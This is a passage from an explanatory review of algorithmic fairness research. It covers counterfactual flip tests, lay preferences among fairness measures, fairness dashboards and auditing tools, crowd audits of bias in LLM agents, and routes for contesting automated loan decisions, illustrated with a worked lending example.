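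The flip test has the same problem with career breaks, which mean different things in a man's record and a woman's. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness lets features such as income change along with sex, and *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) clearly prefers this approach for anyone who regards sex as a social construct. The approach does not fully meet the objection, though, because it still treats sex as separate from its effects. Kasirzadeh and Smart similarly conclude in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that such methods might need an incoherent theory of what race is.

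One reply is that nobody has to change a person's sex or race, only the signal that a decision maker receives. Kusner and colleagues mention experiments that randomise the names on job applications. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) links this approach to Sen and Wasow, who describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that researchers can vary separately. The reply supports using the flip test to describe how software behaves, since a model will score any edited record, but it does not show that the result measures everything people mean by sex discrimination.

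Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, offers a more ambitious reply. Both sides have assumed that an effect of race must hold all else equal, and Leavitt argues that this is a choice. The effect on one decision maker is

Effect = y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

where y is the decision, 1 and 0 stand for the two racial categories, and v and v′ are the other facts in the two files. The flip test makes v and v′ identical. At the opposite extreme, each file contains facts drawn from those found in its own group. Other versions hold some facts fixed and let the rest vary.

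Whether an experiment holds constant the traits associated with ethnicity can change its result. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters preferred a Hispanic candidate when those traits varied with ethnicity, but not when all else was equal.

The same formula helps explain how the lay choices relate to the usual tools. For the career-break model that ignores sex, the all-else-equal effect is zero. If the files reflect how common career breaks are among men and women, the effect is 90% − 60%, or 30 percentage points, which is the demographic parity gap. Conditional statistical parity lies between the two because it holds one feature fixed, such as the type of job, and lets the others differ. Choosing among these measures therefore means deciding which differences between men and women the lender may take as given.

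Leavitt answers the charge that such comparisons are incoherent, but leaves that decision to the researcher. The argument also uses descent to define who belongs to a racial group, so membership stays the same when a neighbourhood or a criminal record changes. Applying it to sex would require some other fixed criterion. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which describe what earlier circumstances would have had to be different. This avoids the assumption that sex or race can change in isolation.

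### Where demographic parity did better

Demographic parity has not always done as badly as it did in the credit study. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with four parents and eight social work students about software that predicts which children are at high risk of abuse. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used such a tool since 2016 to help staff decide which reports to investigate. For each of five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race, the researchers asked whether a fair algorithm should ignore it, label the same share of each group high-risk, or be equally accurate for each group.

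Participants supported equal accuracy (equalized odds) in 66.7% of their answers, demographic parity in 43.3% and ignoring the attribute in 41.7%. Twelve people judged each rule for five attributes, giving 60 answers per rule, so demographic parity received only one more supporting answer than ignoring the attribute.

The contrast with the credit study comes partly from how the questions were asked. Cheng and colleagues let people approve or reject each rule separately, while Luo and colleagues asked for the best measure for each feature. Someone who likes demographic parity but prefers the flip test would count as a supporter of demographic parity in Cheng's study but not in Luo's. In the follow-up, two people included demographic parity in three of their criteria, always alongside the flip test.

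People also understood the same question differently. Some people Cheng and colleagues interviewed said yes to demographic parity because equal rates would be a good sign. Others said no because a fair algorithm need not have equal rates, or because they objected to forcing the rates to match. One person could consistently hold all three opinions and answer either way.

What people count as unfair also depends on the setting. A refused loan is bad for the applicant, but a high-risk label may bring a family help or lead to the parents losing their child. One participant wanted the algorithm to give priority to people of colour because they were more likely to need help, which is closer to the structural critique than anything in the credit studies. Support for demographic parity also varied with the attribute. Seven of the 12 participants wanted it for the child's gender but only three for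 the child's age, since many thought younger children were at greater risk.

Cheng and colleagues showed participants pairs of cases that worked like a flip test, though they didn't call it that. At least ten of the 12 participants would have treated two cases alike when they differed only in the child's gender, the family's race or the alleged abuser's gender. Yet only six wanted the algorithm to ignore race. People can agree that race should make no difference between two otherwise identical families and still want the algorithm to take it into account, for example to correct for past discrimination.

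The survey by Tong and colleagues gives some evidence that people accept unequal results when groups differ. Its 85 participants rated the fairness of systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on the first group was 88% accurate and a model trained only on the second was 78% accurate. The final system could be 88% accurate for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for the first and 78% for the second. Participants gave the unequal system the highest average fairness rating. Its lead over 83% for both was clear, but its lead over 88% for both was less certain. Any preference for the unequal system over 88% for both would be odd, because raising the second group's accuracy to 88% harms nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point.

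This result is weak evidence about base rates and about the public. Tong and colleagues varied accuracy instead of base rates, which they feared would confuse people. They recruited through computer science mailing lists and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. The interviews by Cheng and colleagues are more relevant, although the study was small. Many participants recognised that the risk of abuse might differ between groups, and some rejected demographic parity for that reason.

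### Three teams look for a shared measure

An organisation that consults people usually needs to settle on one policy. In *EARN Fairness*, 18 non-experts each ranked their top three of eight fairness measures for a credit model, then met in three teams to agree on a choice. In the individual rankings, seven people put conditional statistical parity first. Nobody put demographic parity first, although two ranked it third.

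The first team voted and split three to three between conditional statistical parity and the flip test. The second team accepted only unanimous decisions. Its members explained their choices in turn, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote also failed. In the third team, two people dominated a debate between the same two measures. Every team eventually combined the two measures. Two teams put conditional statistical parity first and kept checks on individuals as a backup, while the third began with the flip test.

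These compromises leave the lender with a conflict. If it equalises approval rates within each type of job by lowering the threshold for women, a refused man could use the flip test to show that he would have been approved as a woman. A member of the first team raised almost this objection to group measures. The team agreed to use the flip test when someone complained, but that does not settle whether the lender should approve him, which would undo the equal rates.

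Conditional statistical parity can also hide the injustice that most concerns structural critics, if past discrimination shaped the feature that the measure holds fixed. One participant saw this problem, pointing out that age can affect a person's credit history and employment, and that it is therefore not fair to compare only people who are alike in those respects.

### What authority should these preferences have?

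People affected by a system often know things that its designers miss. Cheng and colleagues describe a proposed tool for scheduling school start times in Boston that was meant to reduce bus costs and improve racial equity but failed for lack of support. Its designers had overlooked the burden on families with children at different schools, especially poorer parents who could not easily change their working hours.

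But consulting people does not produce a single answer. The 12 people whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed were unanimous on only one of 14 pairs of cases. The result can also depend on how votes are counted. In *EARN Fairness*, the flip test beat consistency by six first choices to five. When the researchers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, consistency won 23 to 21.

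Some preferences also rest on mistakes. Comprehension scores in other studies were often low, though participants in the follow-up averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a short test after guidance from a researcher. In the earlier credit study, one person combined consistency with the flip test, believing that a model satisfying one would satisfy the other. The career-break model that uses sex is a counterexample. If each woman with a career break is most similar to other women with career breaks, and likewise for everyone else, the model has perfect consistency, but a quarter of its decisions fail the flip test.

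Prejudice is harder to correct than a mistake about a formula. One participant in the follow-up thought some age groups really were riskier and could understand "a little bias" from a bank. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that experts who simply adopted the most popular choices might build in widespread social biases, and that negotiation would not remove this risk.

Lay people's objections to a model should carry more weight than their approval of it. If one applicant asks why a missing telephone number counts against her, the lender owes her an answer, even if nobody else minds. A vote can't settle whether having a telephone number helps to predict repayment, because that is a question of evidence. If 17 people out of 18 were happy for a model to penalise foreign workers, the eighteenth would still have a legitimate complaint. A majority has a better claim to decide matters on which reasonable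 people differ and nobody loses a basic protection, such as whether to investigate a gap at 5% or at 10%.

Even then, the result depends on who takes part. In the follow-up, 12 of the 18 participants had previously had a loan approved and five had no experience of loans. A lender would have to ask the applicants it has turned down to learn how a refusal affects people.

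## Interfaces for inspecting how a model behaves

An applicant rejected by the lender could inspect its model in two ways. She could read measures that software has already computed, such as the approval ratio, or probe the model herself by giving it inputs and seeing what it returns. Reading the measures is quicker and covers thousands of decisions at once, but other people have chosen the data, the groups and what to measure. Probing lets her test her own suspicions, although a few tests may reveal little about how the model treats other applicants.

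Users mainly read fairness dashboards, though they can also probe the model a little within limits that the designers set. The common design elements help users answer different questions, and each can mislead even a careful reader.

### Editing one case

Editing a record shows what would have changed a decision, and can also expose faults that summary figures miss. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher at a technology company who used the What-If Tool on a model already in production. Changing the value of one feature that should have mattered had no effect on any prediction. The researcher checked the code and found a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model.

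A single edit can also mislead users about how a feature affects a model's predictions. In the tool's income demonstration, raising one person's small capital gains to $20,000 was enough to change the prediction to high income. Yet the most similar person with a high-income prediction had no capital gains. About 90% of people in the data had none, and the model had learned to associate small gains with low income but gave little weight to zero gains. Someone who tried only the $20,000 edit would wrongly conclude that higher gains always make a high-income prediction more likely.

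The What-If Tool decides which people are "most similar" by adding up their differences on each feature. For a numerical feature such as income, it divides the difference between two people by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. For a category such as sex, it adds nothing if the two people match, and if they differ, it adds the probability that two randomly chosen people would match. With equal numbers of men and women, a difference in sex counts as much as half a standard deviation of income. If 90% of applicants were men, it would count as much as 0.82 standard deviations. An applicant who asks which successful borrower was most like her may get a different answer just because the lender has more male customers.

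Some people want to change the model as well as the record. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, designed a loan interface with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan who had applied for loans but had no special knowledge of lending or AI. They wanted to see every attribute the model used and how much each one counted. The model behind the prototype computes

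chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₆x₂₆))

where the x's are an applicant's 26 attributes, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. Users can drag a bar to suggest a different weight. But the prototype does not recalculate any decisions, so someone who cut the weight on postcode could not see who would gain a loan and who would lose one. Knowing a weight is also of limited use to people who don't know what the attribute means. One participant admitted to not really knowing what a credit score of 921 was.

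### Building subgroups

A dashboard that lets users combine features can help them find the people for whom a model works worst. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example in which a model is between 66.6% and 72.2% accurate for every group defined by a single feature, but 40% accurate for one group defined by a combination of features.

The same thing could happen with the loan model, which approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group. Suppose half the creditworthy applicants in each group are women.

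| Creditworthy applicants approved | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 210 of 300 (70%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Group B | 190 of 200 (95%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Both groups | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The model fully satisfies equal opportunity when group and sex are checked separately, but it rejects 35% of creditworthy women in group B and only 5% of creditworthy men in that group.

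Users may not think to check the right combination of features, so FairVis also suggests subgroups. It clusters similar records, works out which features characterise each cluster, and lists the clusters with the worst results first. Some subgroup will always rank worst, but its result may be due to chance. Five features with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average about two per combination. Even in a subgroup of ten creditworthy people with a true approval rate of 80%, chance alone would produce a rate of 60% or lower about 12% of the time.

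Gaps between groups can also be misread. In the FairVis demonstration with COMPAS data, the user becomes suspicious because the false positive rates of Black and white men differ by far more than their base rates do. This comparison is a poor test because, by Chouldechova's identity, false positive rates depend on the odds p/(1−p), where p is the base rate. A modest difference in base rates can therefore go with a larger difference in false positive rates, even if the label is equally reliable for both groups.

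### Similar cases, causal graphs and rules

Loan officers often care more about how two applicants compare than about group averages. For *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from a bank in Italy, then built an interface called FairHIL. The officers concentrated on whether an applicant could afford the loan. One asked why borrowing for a car should lead to a different result than borrowing for healthcare if the applicant could afford both. The data scientists preferred group measures, and one asked how anyone could assess whether two people are similar.

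Both professions liked an early version of a screen for comparing applications but did not understand how it calculated similarity. This matters because simple formulas can produce odd matches. The prototype designed with the 12 lay people averages similarity over all attributes, so two applicants who match on 25 of the 26 attributes but differ completely in income would count as 96% similar. If the lender approved one and refused the other, the pair could look like proof of unfairness, although income may fully explain the different decisions.

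FairHIL's main element is a causal graph, which shows the routes by which one feature may influence another and finally the decision. Silva, an earlier tool for data scientists and novices, also uses causal graphs. A data scientist in the workshops saw that gender affected the bank's decisions through the credit risk level. They said the next step was to ask how the bank calculated that level and whether this route was acceptable, questions that an approval ratio would not have prompted.

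Silva's algorithms infer the arrows from patterns in the data, and different causal histories can produce the same patterns, so the arrows are less certain than they may look. They also don't show whether an influence is acceptable. When the loan officers looked at the bank's applications, one considered the higher rejection rate for foreigners "not so small", while another found nothing unusual in it because nationals usually earn more.

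*FairLoop* (Möhrlein, Käppel and colleagues, 2025) shows users a model's rules by training a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate a neural network that is hard to interpret. When a user deletes an unfair branch, the software relabels the training data to match the edited tree and retrains the network on the new labels. In a simulated cancer clinic, the user deletes a rule that refuses screening to some women. The user keeps the rule that uses gender to choose between breast and prostate screening, which a tool that simply removed gender would also lose.

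The tree only approximates the network, so the network may behave differently in some cases. FairLoop has no built-in fairness measures for checking this, and its developers have not yet tested it with users.

### Moving a threshold

Two public web pages let anyone move a decision threshold with simple controls and see who gains and who loses. One is a loan simulation by Google researchers, where users can make the lender stricter. The other is a courtroom game from *MIT Technology Review* that uses COMPAS scores.

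Suppose a lenient threshold for the loan model would approve 95% of the people who would repay and 60% of those who would default, while a strict threshold would approve 50% and 5%, respectively. As before, these rates are the same in both groups.

| Threshold | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approval ratio | Share of approved who repay (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 810 | 740 | 0.914 | 70%, 51% |
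| Current | 560 | 440 | 0.786 | 86%, 73% |
| Strict | 320 | 230 | 0.719 | 94%, 87% |

The model satisfies equalized odds in every row. The lender can pass the four-fifths threshold by lowering its standards, but then nearly half its borrowers in group B default. It can instead pass a test of predictive parity with a 10-point tolerance by refusing half of all creditworthy applicants.

The What-If Tool can also choose the threshold. Users enter a cost ratio, which is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative, and the software finds the threshold with the lowest weighted total of mistakes. The ratio is initially 1, which treats wrongly approving someone as no worse than wrongly refusing someone. Users who leave it unchanged make that value judgement, perhaps without noticing. At this ratio, the current threshold is the best of the three because it produces 400 mistakes, compared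 with 550 for the strict threshold and 650 for the lenient one. The strict threshold is best once approving a borrower who defaults counts as more than twice as bad as refusing one who would have repaid.

### One score, or an assistant that chooses

An overall score, like the one in FairAware, helps readers quickly find the group that most needs attention. But averaging lets a good result offset a bad one. A model that scores 85 on all four measures has the same average as one that scores 100 on three and 40 on the fourth, but only the second model has an obvious failure to investigate.

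Some tools now use language models to help with the choices that overwhelm many users. In *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the user uploads a dataset, and a language model describes the columns and suggests a protected attribute, an outcome to predict, a fairness measure and a way to reduce bias. The user can accept or change each suggestion. FairAgent then trains an ordinary model and a fairer one, adjusts the second until the measured fairness gap is close to a chosen limit, and displays both for comparison.

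The researchers tested it with five language models on two standard datasets, one about income and one about law students. With a target gap of 5 percentage points, every result came within about a point of the target. Accuracy was less dependable. On the law data, one method for achieving demographic parity gave about 90% accuracy with four of the language models but 72.5% with Gemini 2.0. A non-expert who saw only the Gemini run might have assumed that fairness always lowers accuracy this much.

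The paper reports no user study, so these experiments show that FairAgent can reach a numerical target, but not that it helps non-experts understand or choose well. Newer language models would probably make fewer technical mistakes, but the choice of measure is not just technical. The loan model gets a perfect score on equalized odds but not on demographic parity, and most users will probably accept whichever measure the assistant suggests first. The assistant also starts from the columns in the file, so it can't check for a disadvantage that nobody recorded. The paper's terminology could also confuse a beginner, because it presents statistical parity as a further measure that developers could easily add, when it is another name for demographic parity.

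### What business software offers now

Many companies without data scientists use automated machine learning, or AutoML, to build predictive models. The user supplies a spreadsheet, and the software prepares the data, tries several kinds of model and picks the best. A human resources manager could use it to screen applications or predict who will resign.

In the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined eight AutoML tools from the viewpoint of non-experts in hiring. Four have graphical interfaces (Dataiku, DataRobot, H2O AutoML Studio and Alteryx RapidMiner), and four are code libraries. Very few offered a dashboard with group measures such as demographic parity, and only a few displayed alerts or explanations about fairness. Most did not let users meaningfully adjust fairness settings. Tools that did report fairness mostly showed the final figures without explaining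 what caused a gap. Narayanan also found little help with detecting proxies, so a manager who deleted the sex column might never learn that career breaks carry similar information.

The same thesis names Dataiku and DataRobot among the companies that are already adding bias detection, so the features may exist but be hard to find. Narayanan worked through the tasks as a non-expert might, instead of watching real managers. He chose graphical products partly because they had free or research versions, and the paid versions may offer more. Still, researchers can choose among subgroup searches, causal graphs and chat assistants, while a manager who builds a hiring model in business software may see no fairness figures.

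### How a lender could choose a fair-looking result

A lender can make its model look fair without falsifying anything by choosing which true results to display. It could announce its equal error rates without the approval ratio, or report results by sex without mentioning women in group B. It could also lower the threshold just before an audit and raise it again afterwards.

The choice of group boundaries can also hide a disparity. Suppose the 2,000 applicants fall into four age bands of 500 people each, and the lender approves 200 of the youngest, 300 in each middle band and 200 of the oldest. If it combines the bands into "under 35" and "35 and over", with two bands in each, it approves 500 of 1,000 people in both groups, and the ratio of their approval rates is 1. Across the four original bands, approval rates range from 40% to 60%, and the ratio of the lowest to the highest is 0.67.

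An analyst who tries several sets of age bands and keeps the one with the cleanest chart may have no bad intent and think of this as tidying up. It would help if the lender had to set its groups, measures and threshold before seeing the results, and to record any later change. Publishing counts for narrow age bands would also let outsiders regroup them, although very small counts could identify individual applicants.

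### User audits

People who cannot see a company's data can still test its product. In 2020, Twitter users posted pairs of photographs to find out whose face the site's automatic cropping would keep. The following year, Hong Shen and three colleagues described such efforts as "everyday algorithm auditing". Users notice something odd, share it, suggest explanations and test them together. Their own experience of the situation may help them recognise harms that experts miss. Companies have begun to organise such work, and in 2021 Twitter offered a "bias bounty" for its cropping algorithm.

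Testing one input at a time is slow. IndieLabel, which Michelle Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, helps one person audit software that rates how toxic online comments are. The user rates a small sample of comments, and IndieLabel predicts the user's ratings for the rest of the dataset from many other people's ratings, much as a film site predicts someone's taste from viewers who liked the same films. It can then point to kinds of comments on which the user and the toxicity software would probably disagree, such as insults that a community has reclaimed.

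With this method, a user can rate comments for a few minutes and then search thousands of comments for disagreements with the model. But most of the disagreements it finds are based on predictions of the user's ratings rather than ratings the user has given. The predictions are likely to be least accurate for people whose views few earlier raters shared, and these people may have the most to add. Users therefore need to check examples before reporting a pattern.

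*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for auditing software that generates images from written prompts. Its workflow has two connected loops. In the "investigate" loop, users explore prompts, inspect the images, reflect on them in light of their own experience and report harms. In the "deliberate" loop, they discuss reports and check whether others understand the problem. On the report form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.

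The researchers studied the system with 45 university students, mostly in one session. After a short introduction, the students spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They could then use the discussion forum for three weeks if they wished, and 17 of them left 62 comments. Altogether the students wrote 164 reports.

Comparing images from different prompts proved especially useful, as 74% of the reports did so. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to the much higher-quality images for "Indian people". The student wrote that the difference was unfair to people from Pakistan like themselves.

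The students also tended to look for the kinds of bias that others had already looked for. Race and gender made up about 69% of their tags for affected groups, and nobody combined income with age, for example. Students who viewed more of the system's worked examples reported more harms for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but several submitted close variations on the examples. More motivated students may also have both viewed more examples and reported more harms.

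Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry then reviewed the system and some of the reports. All found the reports informative and could imagine using side-by-side comparison in their own work. This is encouraging, but the study did not test whether any company changed a product as a result, which would be stronger evidence.

Verifying the reports was harder. The researchers recruited 84 online workers to check whether each report made the harm understandable, and on average about 80% agreed that it did. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that some of these reports came from people in marginalised groups that were underrepresented among the workers. A company that acted only on reports with majority support could therefore discard the unusual knowledge it had consulted users to get.

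### A crowd audit of 506 choices by AI agents

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) extended user auditing to AI agents, which are language models that make choices and act for people. An agent that assumes a user would rather phone a clinic than book online may do little harm once, but such assumptions could add up over many errands.

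To find everyday decisions, the researchers used a US government survey of how people spend their time, which sorts activities into 17 broad areas. They paired 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, giving 804 combinations. For each one:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse.
2. It played 20 different characters from each social group, and each character made a choice.
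3. The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of choosing the same action.
4. They kept the case if the gap was statistically significant. If not, GPT-5.4 could rewrite the situation up to three times.
5. Two researchers removed situations that gave away which social characteristic the test concerned, or that made no sense.

The remaining 506 cases covered all 17 areas. For instance, very conservative characters preferred paper to digital services, and non-binary characters repeatedly chose more privacy. In 48.6% of the cases, at least one group was unanimous, even though its 20 characters had different backgrounds and personalities.

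The search was designed to find gaps, so the 506 cases are not an estimate of how common gaps are. With four attempts at the usual 5% significance level, a combination with no real bias would have up to a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% chance of producing a case. Chance alone would therefore produce up to about 150 cases out of 804, so it cannot explain most of the 506. Two other language models reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 rerun cases. But those models used the same characters, and if GPT-5.4 had already given the non-binary ones private personalities, the other models may only have reproduced those personalities.

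The researchers then showed the same 306 cases to 500 US adults, two at a time, and asked which one an AI-bias review should prioritise. In the first phase, 199 people made 10 comparisons each and explained their choices, and in the second, 301 people made 20 each without explanations. Together they made 8,010 comparisons. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turned these into a priority score β for each case, so that

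P(people choose case i over case j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Participants barely agreed with each other. On repeated pairs, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Their combined answers still showed patterns. The model identified 36 cases with clearly higher priority and 34 with clearly lower priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the answers. A case about socialising before a job interview ranked highest, and one about extending a child's bedtime reading ranked lowest.

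Unanimity and high stakes both raised a case's priority, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the gap. The effect of unanimity was 0.36, which on the Bradley–Terry scale would mean that people chose such a case about 59% of the time over an otherwise similar one. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology (a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity). Every case had a significant gap, so participants never had to weigh a large gap against a trivial one, and the result does not show that people would ignore size in general. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the differences in priority, so an audit limited to fields such as health or education would leave out many cases that concerned people.

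More troublingly, 24 of the 88 participants read gaps in the AI's choices as reflecting traits of real groups, even though the instructions made clear that the AI was playing roles. They did so in 45 of the 451 usable explanations. One participant called liberals "too lazy" because the liberal characters had ordered through an app. In other explanations, people judged whether group membership was a good reason for the choice and whether the result matched their expectations.

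| | The gap matches expectations | The gap contradicts expectations, or there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership is not a good reason | Stereotype, flagged (40) | Arbitrary, flagged (27) |
| Group membership may be a good reason | Realistic, set aside (28) | Distorted, flagged (51) |

A stereotype can escape review because the auditor believes it. When male characters called a caregiver more often than female ones, one participant thought the numbers were wrong because, in their view, women pay more attention to children. Cases about gender identity had the lowest priority overall, although the non-binary characters in a case sometimes all made the same choice. For example, a case in which every non-binary character made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one ranked 276th out of 306. The researchers did not establish why. They recommend using crowd rankings to guide further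 investigation, keeping dissenting views visible, and including people from the groups concerned.

### What teachers in Hawai`i would audit

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O`ahu and asked them what an auditing tool should look for, rather than asking a large crowd to rank ready-made cases. Public schools in Hawai`i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and 15 of the 22 educators already used AI in their teaching.

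Local knowledge affected which AI outputs educators saw as a problem. Before the workshops, the researchers worked with local educators to choose examples of AI output. One was a maths puzzle about friends picking pineapples, which ChatGPT or Gemini had written for children in Honolulu. A fairness diagnostic would find nothing wrong with this puzzle, which does not compare any groups. Many of the educators found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai`i. They would have preferred something from their students' lives, such as taro.

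Traditional stories and proverbs often have several legitimate versions, so there may be no single correct text to check an AI answer against. Some educators wanted to check a source by seeing who wrote it, who that person's teacher was, and who had taught the teacher. Others wanted a display of whose views an answer included and whose it left out, for example when it gave the US government's account of Hawaiian history but not Queen Lili`uokalani's.

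Some of the educators did not see the pineapple puzzle as biased, and some had never heard of a traditional bamboo stamp that an image generator had misrepresented. A participant who identified as Native Hawaiian thought that new teachers from the mainland would use such an image without questioning it. The educators also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool, with suggestions ranging from state education officials to individual schools.

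The workshops produced sketches rather than a working tool, and 22 educators from two schools cannot represent all of Hawai`i. But the workshops do expose a weakness in the crowd audit. People without local knowledge can often tell that a uniform group looks suspicious, but they may not recognize a pineapple as the problem. Crowds are useful for comparing many cases, but people with local knowledge need to choose which cases to include.

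### A screen for the loan model

The same questions about sources and missing perspectives would improve a dashboard for the lender. The screen below is an illustration with invented details, including the history, and nobody has tested the design.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The lender uses this model to decide who gets a personal loan. It introduced the model to reduce losses from defaults. Loan officers can overrule it. |
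| Origin of the data | The model learned from the lender's past borrowers. The lender doesn't know whether people it refused would have repaid, so some figures below are estimates. |
| Local history | Banks refused to lend in many of group B's neighbourhoods for decades. A local historian wrote this entry from city archives. |
| All applicants | Approved: 560 of 1,000 in group A, 440 of 1,000 in group B. |
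| People who would repay | Approved: 480 of 600 in group A, 320 of 400 in group B. Lowest combination: 130 of 200 women in group B. |
| People the model approved | Repay: 480 of 560 in group A, 320 of 440 in group B. |
| Choices behind the figures | The credit committee set the threshold before seeing results by group. Controls show other thresholds and groupings. |
| Test the model | Edit a copy of your own record and see whether the decision changes. |
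| Not covered | People who never applied because they expected a refusal. |

The figures are the same as before, but the surrounding rows prompt different questions. An applicant who reads about the purpose might ask whether the lender also tried to reduce wrongful refusals. The local history is a possible reason for the different base rates, although the screen cannot prove that it explains all of the difference. The row for women in group B shows their lower approval rate, which the equal totals do not show.

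More text may also mean that fewer people read the figures, so the lender would need to test the screen with applicants, perhaps by asking them to explain it. The lender should not write all the entries itself, because it has an interest in describing its purpose generously and its history briefly. Readers can judge an entry better if they know who wrote it and from what records.

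## How people can contest what a model does

An applicant who spots a problem on the lender's screen still has to persuade someone to act on it. Contesting a decision, a rule or the use of a system means challenging it before someone who can change it. A refused applicant might want the lender to approve her loan, change the threshold for everyone, or stop using models to make lending decisions. In the table below, "standing" means the right to bring a challenge.

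| What she needs | Against one refusal | Against the rule behind many refusals | Against using a model at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a model helped to refuse her | That the rule exists and whom it covers | That the lender plans to use a model, while it can still change its mind |
| Reasons | Which facts in her record counted against her | Why the lender chose this threshold and these inputs | What problem the model should solve, and why other solutions would not do |
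| Evidence | Her own record, with any corrections | Decisions and outcomes for many applicants | Trial results, costs and a comparison with loan officers |
| Standing | Her own | Hers, or that of an association or regulator | That of customers, residents or their representatives |
| Forum | An internal review, an ombudsman or a court | A regulator or a court | A legislature, a city council or a company board |
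| Power | Someone who can grant the loan | Someone who can order a new rule | Someone who can stop the project |

A complaint can fail because it reaches the wrong person. A loan officer who reviews one refusal may be able to approve that loan but not change the approval threshold, and a judge who strikes down the threshold may have no say over whether the lender uses models.

### Why group figures do not settle one case

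The lender was wrong in 80 of its 560 refusals in group B (14.3%) and 120 of its 440 in group A (27.3%), but a refused applicant cannot tell from these totals whether her own refusal was wrong. If an applicant from group B argued from these figures, the lender could answer that about 86% of its refusals in that group were right. An applicant from group A would seem to have nearly twice as good a case, just because of his group.

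A refused applicant can't prove that she would have repaid, because she never got the loan. But she may be able to show that the lender recorded her income wrongly, overlooked a relevant fact or broke its own rule. New information of this kind matters more than a second opinion. Suppose 100 refused applicants from group B appeal, and 14 of them would have repaid. A reviewer who judged independently but no better than the model would approve 80% of those 14 and 20% of the other 86, which is about 11 people who would repay and 17 who wouldn't.

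The group figures are more useful for challenging the model's rule than for challenging an individual decision. The model refuses 35% of creditworthy women in group B, and a regulator could ask the lender to explain that rate without deciding whether any particular woman should have had a loan.

### What design studies have tested

The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that a right to human intervention is of little use unless developers build ways to exercise it into the system. Henrietta Lyons and colleagues then studied submissions from people and organisations to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework, which included contestability as a principle. The submissions disagreed about what contestability requires, but mostly treated it as a protection for individuals, much like an appeal against a human decision. Such an appeal is better suited to challenging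 a single refusal than to challenging the rule behind it.

In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues used earlier research to develop a broader framework for making AI systems open to challenge. Its five system features and six development practices included ways to request human review and tools that let outsiders scrutinise a system. They later made a video of an imaginary city camera car that residents could challenge, and discussed it with 17 civil servants. The interviews revealed obstacles inside a city government, but did not test whether residents could use the features.

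Experiments with members of the public have had mixed results. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared several ways of appealing a social media platform's moderation decisions. None of them made people feel more in control, or see the decisions as fairer or more accountable, than having no appeal at all. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision, to automation and to the aim of moderating content. They had no useful way to raise the last two objections through a form for appealing one decision.

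In a 2023 experiment closer to the lender's case, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge a loan process that varied in whether it offered explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. But when Lyons and colleagues asked people in 2022 to choose between review processes, people preferred human reviewers, a chance to take part and a quick answer. These results are compatible, because people may want a human to hear their appeal even if knowing that an employee oversees the model doesn't reassure them.

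People who depend on a system may also be harder to reassure than the general public. Researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that benefit recipients were the most sceptical of automated welfare decisions, according to the German science news service idw. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of such systems. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for realistic guesses. A city that tested an appeal process on the general public could therefore misjudge how claimants would see it.

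None of these experiments shows whether appeals correct more wrong decisions. Perceived fairness is a poor measure of this, since a polite and well-explained review could satisfy people the lender wrongly refused. A lender could get better evidence by offering a new appeal route to a random half of refused applicants, then comparing how many refusals it reversed in each half and how many of those applicants repaid their loans.

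### European rights to human review and explanation

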